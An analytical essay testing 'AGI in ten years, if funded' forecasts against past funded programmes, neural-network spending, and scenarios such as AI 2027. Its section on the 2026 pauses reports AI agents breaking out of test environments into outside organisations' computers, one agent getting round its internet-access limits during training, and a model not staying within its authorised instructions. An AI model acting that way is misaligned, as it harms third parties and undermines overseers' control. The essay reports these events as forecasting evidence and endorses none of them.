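In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference in Oxford that a simulated human brain could be built within ten years. Since 2005 he had led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, Switzerland, which was simulating a small piece of rat brain. His claim matters here because Armstrong and Sotala later singled out brain emulation as a route to AGI that might need only sustained work rather than new insights.

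A faithful simulation of a human brain would presumably be able to think, so Markram's claim comes closer to promising AGI than Lenat's or Fuchi's. Markram proposed the European Union's Human Brain Project and at first helped to lead it. The project centred on simulation but also aimed to combine data about the brain, develop computing tools and help medical research. Its planned budget in 2013 was about €1 billion over ten years, but it had received about €600 million by the time it ended in September 2023.

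In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project. They objected to its management and narrow focus, and many thought researchers knew too little about the brain to simulate a whole one. Markram's side replied that the critics had misunderstood the project, and that its purpose was to bring scattered knowledge together. In 2015 mediators agreed with many of the complaints, and the project changed its leadership and gave up the aim of simulating a complete human brain within the decade. It later produced detailed brain atlases and a shared computing platform.

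Also in 2015, Markram's group in Lausanne published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. No one had simulated a whole human brain in biological detail by 2019, the end of the ten years he had estimated.

Markram never received ten years of full funding for the simulation. The project received about 60% of the planned sum, and much of that money went to other work after 2015. Critics' main scientific objection was that a simulation needs data on how neurons connect and behave, which a larger computer does not provide. Funding could have paid for more measurements, but nobody knew how many years those would take or which details of a neuron mattered.

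### Programmes that reached their goals

Advocates of a large AGI project usually prefer other precedents. The table uses Levin and Maas's figures for length and cost.

| Programme | Length | Cost | State of knowledge at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 3.5 years | About 0.4% of GDP at its peak | Physicists understood fission and had identified the main engineering problems |
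| Apollo | About 8 years | About 0.4% of GDP at its peak | Rockets had already carried two people into space |
| Human Genome Project | 13 years | About $400 million a year in 2020 dollars | Biologists had a working method for reading DNA |

In 2020, 0.4% of American GDP was about $80 billion, or 200 times the annual cost of the genome project. Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year, roughly 0.002% of American GDP in the late 1980s, which is about the same share as the genome project. Biologists reached a very ambitious goal with a similar share, so the lack of an Apollo-sized budget doesn't explain on its own why Strategic Computing failed.

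The better explanation is what the researchers knew at the start. Roland and Shiman observe that managers can plan a system as complex as the Apollo spacecraft, which had more than seven million parts, when all the components are "in hand or within reach". They can then put more money and people into any component that falls behind. Strategic Computing depended on components that nobody had invented, and managers could not predict when someone would invent them.

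Even the successful programmes ran into unexpected problems. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos found that plutonium would not work in the simple gun-type bomb they were designing, so they had to switch to implosion, a much harder method. The Manhattan Project could recover from this setback because it was already pursuing several designs and several ways of making fissile material. The Human Genome Project finished two years ahead of its 15-year plan but left about 8% of the genome unread, and other scientists did not complete it until 2022.

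Settled theory doesn't guarantee fast development either. Levin and Maas also mention LIGO, an observatory built to detect the gravitational waves Einstein predicted in 1916. LIGO took 19 years to develop, at less than $33 million a year. Nobody offered it a larger budget, which might have shortened that time.

These programmes took from 3.5 to 19 years, so an AGI researcher who has them in mind could easily estimate 5 to 15 years. The comparison is useful only if research has already reached the stage where large funding could greatly shorten the time to AGI. Levin and Maas point out that nine premature, failed attempts at AGI would not prevent a tenth from succeeding.

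### The 1976 fusion plan

A fusion reactor would produce electricity by joining light atomic nuclei at about 100 million degrees. The American government had paid for research on this since 1951 and had often heard predictions of success. In 1976 its energy research agency, ERDA, published an unusually careful set of conditional estimates. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* gave five funding plans, called "Logics", each with its own date for a demonstration reactor.

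| Plan | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | An arbitrary level of research | Possibly never | Not given |
| II | Growing, but new projects wait for money | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Ample, within reason | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Money a secondary concern | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | All reasonable requests met at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

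Plan IV would have cost less in total than plan II because the government would have had to run the laboratories for fewer years. Plan V is closest to what the AGI researchers mean by full funding, and its date was 14 years away.

The planners expected that spending 2.7 times as much per year would cut the time by more than half. Plan II averages about $580 million a year over the 28 fiscal years from 1978 to 2005, and plan V about $1.55 billion a year over the 13 years to 1990. Under the formula for serial work, this implies that only about 14% of the work had to be done in sequence. ERDA could assume such a small share partly because the faster plans would begin new machines before the earlier ones had given all their results, which it admitted could increase the risk.

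Plan III gave different dates for the demonstration reactor under the same budget, depending on what the experiments showed. In 1979, the physicists would assess the leading design and rate the results good, fair or poor. If they then waited for more information before choosing the next machine, the reactor could be delayed from 1998 to 2004. A reactor based on one of the less developed designs would not operate until about 2007.

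The government did not fund plan III. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) recounts that in 1976 the administration chose a slower pace, with a demonstration reactor between 2005 and 2010. Congress objected, and in 1980 it passed a law setting a target date of 2000, but it never provided the necessary money. The next table compares two of the plans with what Congress provided, in millions of 1978 dollars. The last column uses Rowberg's adjustment for inflation.

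| Fiscal year | Plan II | Plan III | Provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 322 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 231 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |

From 1978 to 1998, Congress provided only about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or 29% of the cost of plan III, mainly because energy prices fell and the crisis of the 1970s passed. The Department of Energy (1985) wrote that the need for fusion had not diminished but was now less urgent. There were also technical doubts. Congress's auditors had warned that nobody knew whether fusion would be commercially viable (GAO, 1979). A government advisory board feared that settling too early on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber and the leading design, might delay a better reactor (ERAB, 1986).

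The government never carried out plan III, so the lack of a demonstration reactor in 1998 doesn't show that the plan was wrong. By 1982 funding had fallen below even plan II. Actual funding most closely matches plan I, under which ERDA said that a practical fusion system might never exist, and none exists yet.

The steps that were funded provide a partial test of the plan. Plan III scheduled the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, a large experiment at Princeton, for mid-1981, but it began operating in December 1982, about 18 months late. A congressional committee expected it to give the first major demonstration of breakeven, the point at which fusion produces as much power as the machine uses to heat the fuel. It did not reach that target. According to Rowberg, the largest tokamaks had reached only about 60% of breakeven by 2000, and a power station would need more than ten times breakeven. Later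 budget cuts may explain some of the shortfall, but these results suggest that the rest of plan III would probably have slipped even with full funding.

An earlier and less accurate estimate came in 1971, when the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it could show fusion to be scientifically feasible by 1980 with adequate funding. Annual funding rose more than sixfold in real terms between 1971 and 1977, but no one had demonstrated this by the end of 1980. The commission's supporters could answer that the increase came too late or was still too small, since "adequate" does not specify an amount.

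### When lack of money is a good defence

Lack of money is a good excuse for a missed date when the plan specified a sum that was never received, as Goertzel's 2010 budget did. Plan III was more detailed and gave a budget for every year. The excuse is much weaker for Cyc, which was funded for decades, and does not apply to the Fifth Generation project at all.

An estimate can't be tested if its supporters can decide afterwards what full funding meant. If a project that asked for $25 million receives $25 million and fails, they can say that it needed $50 million, or needed the money sooner. To prevent this, a researcher would have to name the sum and the date by which it must arrive, and say what the team should have achieved halfway through. The fusion planners did most of this, including setting dates for judging the physics, but few AGI researchers have.

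The complaint that managers misdirected the money is harder to assess, because supporters can make it after any failure, since every failed project spent money on things that didn't work. It is partly true of Strategic Computing and the Human Brain Project, where leaders quarrelled and goals changed. Large programmes attract politicians and rivals and go through changes of leadership, so a forecast should allow for some mismanagement.

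When a programme was only partly funded, a donor can still check whether the funded parts finished on time and worked as predicted. If they did, the estimate for the rest is more credible. By this standard, speech recognition did well in Strategic Computing and computer vision did badly. The first large step of the fusion plan had a mixed result.

These cases suggest that large budgets produced results on or near schedule when researchers already had most of the components or knew how to make them. Funding didn't reliably produce missing components, and several programmes changed their goals when one failed to appear. This fits Levin and Maas's idea of a runway. None of the programmes directly tested an AGI researcher's estimate, because none funded a specified design with the requested sum for the stated number of years.

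These eight programmes are also a small sample, included because they are famous. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo for succeeding, and the Fifth Generation project and the Human Brain Project for disappointing. A programme that delivered roughly what it had promised a year or two late is much less likely to have a book written about it. The sample therefore can't show what proportion of well-funded programmes meet their dates.

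## Neural networks as an approach funded at scale

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, much of it on data centres that train and run large neural networks. The total is 29,000 times the cost of Goertzel's 2010 plan. No other approach to AGI has come nearly as close to full funding, and several early backers of neural networks made predictions that can now be checked.

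### From a pledge to $725 billion a year

In December 2015 OpenAI's founders announced a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. They expected to spend only a tiny part of the money in the next few years and said it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach. Donors eventually gave about $130 million.

OpenAI later said its leaders concluded in early 2017 that AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of computing a year. They did not think a non-profit could raise that much. In 2019 they created a company whose investors could earn a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

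| Year | Money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pledges to OpenAI | $1 billion |
| 2019 | Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI | $1 billion |
| 2023 | Microsoft's further investment, according to press reports | $10 billion |
| 2025 | Capital spending by the four companies | $410 billion |
| 2026 | Their planned capital spending | $725 billion |

The first three amounts were for one laboratory, while the last two cover four companies and include warehouses and ordinary cloud services. Still, Berg and Ho calculate that the same share of the American economy as the Manhattan Project took at its peak would be about $122 billion a year today, a sixth of the spending planned for 2026.

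The large sums came after results. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI five months after it had shown GPT-2, a language model that could stay on topic for only a couple of paragraphs. The $10 billion followed less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. Eight researchers working at or with Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, before either investment and before any laboratory was spending billions of dollars on language models. Funding on the present scale came later and paid for enlarging and improving the transformer.

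### How much of the money pays for research

The four companies do not publish the share of their capital spending that supports research towards AGI, but it can be roughly estimated. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Epoch AI has also estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion, or roughly 70%, on research and training. If all three companies divided their computing this way, their research and training used 14% to 21% of the world's total.

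The same share of $725 billion would be about $100 billion to $150 billion. This estimate could be too low because it leaves out research at Google, Meta and the Chinese companies. It could also be too high because answering users' questions probably takes a growing share of the computing, and some of the capital spending has nothing to do with AI. Still, it is close to the $100 billion a year that participants in the AGI-09 survey may have had in mind when they considered massive funding. Many of them feared that funders would choose the wrong targets, and since most favoured integrative designs, they might well say that funders have done so.

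### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has given almost the same date for AGI for more than 25 years. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a 2009 blog post, he wrote that for the past ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. His most likely year was still 2025, but his expected value, the probability-weighted average of possible dates, was 2028. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) gives Legg's 90% confidence interval as 2018 to 2036.

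At the end of 2011 Legg left the forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long tail of later dates. He assumed that nothing as extreme as a nuclear war would happen, but attached no condition about funding. The description is enough to work out the date to which he gave even odds. In a log-normal distribution, with times measured from the date of the forecast,

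median = mean^(2/3) × mode^(1/3) = 16^(2/3) × 13^(1/3) ≈ 14.9 years.

His 50% date was therefore about 2027, so the later version, a 50% chance by 2028, is nearly the same.

Legg's intermediate predictions were less accurate. According to Al Fin, he expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but no supercomputer sustained that speed on the standard test until 2022. In 2011 he expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI", a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. By the end of 2019 separate neural networks could do each of these things. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, could handle text, images, games and a robot arm, but not sound.

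In 2009 he also guessed that deep belief networks, liquid computation, slow feature analysis and similar techniques would, within ten years, produce models able to play the role of the brain's cortex in an AGI. He was right about the general direction, since some of these are kinds of neural network, but none became the basis of today's leading systems. His predicted date for AGI, 2028, could still prove right.

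Legg's forecast has also been less consistent than the constant 50% suggests. About half the probability in his 2011 distribution fell before the end of 2026. Someone who still held that distribution, and thought AGI had not arrived by then, would now give it only about a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Yet Legg was still "comfortable" with 50% in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In November he raised this to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Either recent progress has made him more optimistic about the next two years, or his target has become easier.

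The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that the 50% refers to an artificial agent able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI, which would be 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. His early posts said only "human level", which could mean either minimal or full AGI.

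### Predictions from company leaders

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the charter, OpenAI says it expects to need substantial resources but gives no year for reaching AGI.

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, made the clearest early link between money and time. In 2019 he told the *Financial Times* that the company would spend Microsoft's $1 billion within five years, and possibly much faster, with the aim of running a neural network the size of a human brain. His estimate was conditional on funding, but it concerned the network's size and not its ability. It was too optimistic about size, because a human brain has very roughly 100 trillion connections and OpenAI had announced no model with that many adjustable values by 2024, when it was spending several times the original $1 billion every year.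 Size also turned out to be a poor guide to ability, since OpenAI's o1 model could by then answer difficult multiple-choice science questions about as well as people with doctorates in the subject.

The leaders' later predictions include timelines. In January 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected powerful capabilities within two to three years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put AGI three to five years away. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he thought it could still be five to ten years away, by May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or sooner, and in October 2026 he said two to three years. His estimate lengthened during 2025, when companies spent $410 billion, and then shortened. He also acknowledged that some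 of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take the technology seriously, so the dates are not purely forecasts.

Two other predictions by people who believe in neural networks were too optimistic. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training them. Hospitals still employ radiologists. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was true within Anthropic and some of its customers, but his original words read more naturally as a claim about all code, and that claim was wrong. By Anthropic's own figures, AI wrote just over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026. Both predictions were about changes to how people work, which depend on more than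 how well AI does in tests.

### The position in December 2026

On tests, the approach has advanced faster than most forecasters expected. The table uses the results that Todd collected in October 2026.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
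| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and on that they were right.

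On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Inc. Russia reports that the original proof ran to more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed independent technical checks by 27 November, and the main ones succeeded. Mathematicians have not yet worked through the result, and the Clay Institute, which awards the prize, has not recognised it.

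In early December, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many of the ways that make a model useful. He kept using an older rival for most of his work. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis thinks researchers still have to solve continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning. Without continuous learning, a model does not update its underlying knowledge when it encounters something new, unlike an office worker in the first week of a job.

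Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI already exists, but Legg told the *Financial Times* that such claims were premature. In 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny the arrival of AGI when it came.

Legg's two stages partly explain the disagreement. He expected AI to match ordinary people first and make exceptional discoveries later. If the recent proofs hold, AI has made discoveries worthy of a great mathematician while still lacking abilities that most adults have. People can reasonably disagree about whether AGI is here, depending on whether they focus on AI's best work or on the abilities it lacks. If AGI has to match people across nearly all cognitive work, the better view is that it is not here yet.

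### Forecasts that assume the fastest possible progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its forecasts assume that companies move about as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude delays that are deliberate or caused by lack of money.

The first input is computing. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* examines bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and estimates that the world's AI computing capacity will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. That capacity would then equal 100 million Nvidia H100 chips.

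The forecasters then extend the trend in the length of software tasks AI can complete to the point where AI can do all the programming of the best engineers at a leading company. Finally, these AI programmers speed up AI research, producing better AI researchers that speed it up further. In the scenario, AI reaches the programming milestone in March 2027 and far surpasses people in every field by the end of that year. The scenario follows the course of events the group then thought most likely, so its dates are earlier than the group's medians.

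Todd cites the project's own estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would become 37 to 47 months, and the scenario would end between about May 2028 and March 2029. Revenue has been ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

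The main criticism concerns the middle step. One version of the trend assumes that each doubling in task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then all the doublings there could ever be take

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The forecast therefore reaches tasks of unlimited length in under four years, whether AI starts with tasks of one minute or one hour. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires 11 doublings. This would take 49 months with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, but 31 months with the accelerating curve. A few years of data are hardly enough to distinguish the two curves.

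The last step is also hard to check, because nobody has measured how much AI programming speeds up research when people or a limited supply of chips still hold up the rest. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent organisations test influential models of this kind as rigorously as scientists test climate models, which they say does not yet happen. The scenario's good record so far mostly concerns the early steps and provides little evidence about the feedback between AI and AI research, which accounts for most of the later speed.

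### AGI by about 2030, or slower progress

In March 2025 Todd published an argument that reaches a similar date by a different route. He held that either AI becomes good enough to transform AI research by around 2030, or progress slows. The argument runs as follows:

1. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms make the same computing go about three times further each year. Together, effective computing grows about twelvefold.
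2. At that rate, by around 2028 someone will have trained a model with 300,000 times the effective computing of GPT-4. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about the same size.
3. That training run would cost roughly $10 billion, which the largest companies can afford. A further tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and the one after it trillions.
4. Electricity, chip factories and the supply of researchers would reach their limits at around the same time. AI chips might use 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%.
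5. Growth in computing and research staff therefore slows between about 2028 and 2032. Since discoveries are most likely while both are growing fastest, the chance of reaching AGI in any given year falls after that.

He gave the two outcomes roughly even odds, though he said his figure could range from 30% to 80% depending on the day.

The date in this argument depends on how long companies can keep increasing their spending, whereas researchers who say "ten years, if funded" appear to be estimating how much work AGI requires. If AGI needs twice as much computing as the limits allow, the argument gives a much later date, even though the work has only doubled.

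One of its calculations overstates the slowdown. It gives over 14 years, instead of 2.5, for a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 if computing and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year instead of threefold. But growth of 50% in each multiplies effective computing by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 a year, so the step would take about seven years. The 14-year figure is right only if their combined growth is 50% a year. A seven-year step would still be slow, but AGI in the late 2030s would remain quite possible.

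Epoch AI's work supports the idea of a slowdown from another direction. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using the result:

| Company's investment in computing | Main task | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 |
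| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4–5 |

OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and the total was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. At that rate it would own a trillion dollars' worth by about 2030, but the longer delays would push this back to about 2035.

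The slowdown was not obvious by 2026. The four companies' spending plans for that year were in the range that the argument had treated as difficult, and the record for the largest single AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the record for one site can rise faster than a company's total capacity, so this growth does not refute the estimate of longer delays. Power may not be the first limit either. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* found that data centres spread across the United States could probably draw 2 to 45 gigawatts by the end of the decade. If the links between them were fast enough, they could support training runs up to 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

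The most serious objection to the argument is that AI could reach superhuman scores on tests before 2030 without becoming AGI. Training by trial and error works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but most professional work includes vague tasks that take months and have no answer to check. If programming is half of a software engineer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1/(0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times faster. The reply is that AI has managed steadily longer tasks, and that a long task can often be divided into short ones. A critic answers that self-driving cars, whose task is much narrower, still depend on restricted areas and remote human helpers after many years of investment.

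A reader of the original argument made a smaller objection about cost. Each new generation of GPT models has traditionally used about 100 times as much raw computing as the last. By that convention, a model two generations beyond GPT-4 would need about 30,000 racks of the chips expected in 2027, which would cost $360 billion at around $12 million per rack. The original argument's cost estimate is much lower because it counts better algorithms as part of the increase. Spending could therefore reach its limits one generation earlier than the argument's labels suggest.

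### What a national project could add

Berg and Ho asked how large a training run the American government could carry out if it gathered the country's AI computing into one project. They assumed annual spending of $244 billion for three years. That is 0.8% of the economy, the same share NASA received at its peak and twice the share Levin and Maas give for the Apollo programme.

Their first calculation multiplies this budget by what chips can do per dollar. An H100 chip provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar, and they expected this to improve by 30% a year. They set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware and assumed a run of 100 days in which the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed. Simpler arithmetic doubles that speed. The total is

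0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

As a check, they projected Nvidia's sales in the United States, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two estimates. It is about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, and the project could reach it by the end of 2027, around two years early. The wait from July 2025, when they published the estimate, would fall from about four and a half years to two and a half.

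The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho did not think this would delay the project, because energy companies already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027 and the government can legally give one customer priority.

The four companies now plan to spend almost three times the $244 billion budget in 2026, so a national project would contribute more by centralising control than by adding money. Berg and Ho estimate that simply putting existing computing under one organisation would bring the largest training runs forward by about a year, because the leading project would have four to five times as much computing.

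They acknowledge that the government might start such a project only in a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, and that a sudden increase in demand would raise prices. Developers also need time for trial runs before they risk a very large one, and GPT-4.5 reportedly took longer and more effort than OpenAI had expected. The greater limitation is that the calculation includes no step from 2 × 10²⁹ operations to AGI. A funder can use it to estimate how soon a project could carry out the training, but not whether the result would be worth having.

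### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities that was supposed to be isolated, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then spent two weeks with part of the training that prepares its newest models for release paused, and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

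In September another OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. The company said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, as the Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its instructions authorised.

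Lack of money caused none of these delays. They violate the assumption behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts, and they show that even a fully funded project could be slowed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of delays caused by AI itself at 10%, but most researchers who say "ten years, if funded" have not mentioned such delays. The omission is understandable, because developers have no reason to stop work on a weak system, and nearly everyone making such estimates was working on one.

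So far the pauses have caused only short delays. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by early December, about two months after the planned release of its predecessor. If companies lost two months in every year, a five-year estimate would become six years, a small change compared with the differences between forecasters. Rivals can also keep working while one company pauses.

Longer delays would need an agreement or a law. In September, Amodei called for companies to slow development, and Zvi reports that Amodei has since published a second essay on what legislation should include. OpenAI has agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. According to CNA, Legg thought that Amodei's proposal to slow the release of new models without stopping it was "worth considering". People who believe they are so close to a goal rarely discuss approaching it more slowly, and no forecast based on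 spending or chips would have predicted this discussion.

### What one well-funded approach can prove

The progress of neural networks shows that an approach can advance very quickly with enough money. It cannot yet confirm that AGI takes 5 to 15 years from full funding, partly because there is no agreement on when full funding began.

| Start of full funding | 5 years later | 15 years later |
|---|---|---|
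| 2019, Microsoft's first investment | 2024 | 2034 |
| 2023, its $10 billion investment | 2028 | 2038 |
| 2025, capital spending of $410 billion | 2030 | 2040 |

A supporter could make the range fit AGI in any year from 2024 to 2040 by choosing the starting date. Legg's date of 2028 fits two of the three rows.

The successful approach is also easy to identify in hindsight. If a donor in 2009 had put $100 billion into the designs that most AGI-09 participants preferred, the money would have gone to systems such as OpenCog. Suppose ten groups of researchers each estimate that their own approach would take ten years, and one group is right. Only one estimate in ten was correct, but anyone who looks only at the successful group will conclude that such researchers can be trusted.

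The same caution applies to successful forecasters. If 20 people picked dates at random between 2015 and 2075, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of them came within two years of AGI's arrival, for almost any arrival year in that range. Legg deserves more credit than a random guesser because he gave a full probability distribution and kept to it in public. But far fewer people now quote Arel, who predicted AGI by 2019, or Goertzel, who thought 2020 was achievable with a concerted effort.

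Investors in neural networks had some evidence, from scaling laws, of how much another billion dollars would improve the systems. Supporters of hand-coded knowledge, brain emulation and cognitive architectures can fairly say that nobody has given their designs comparable funding. But to cite the success of neural networks in support of their own approaches, they would need to show that their systems also improve measurably with each increase in resources.
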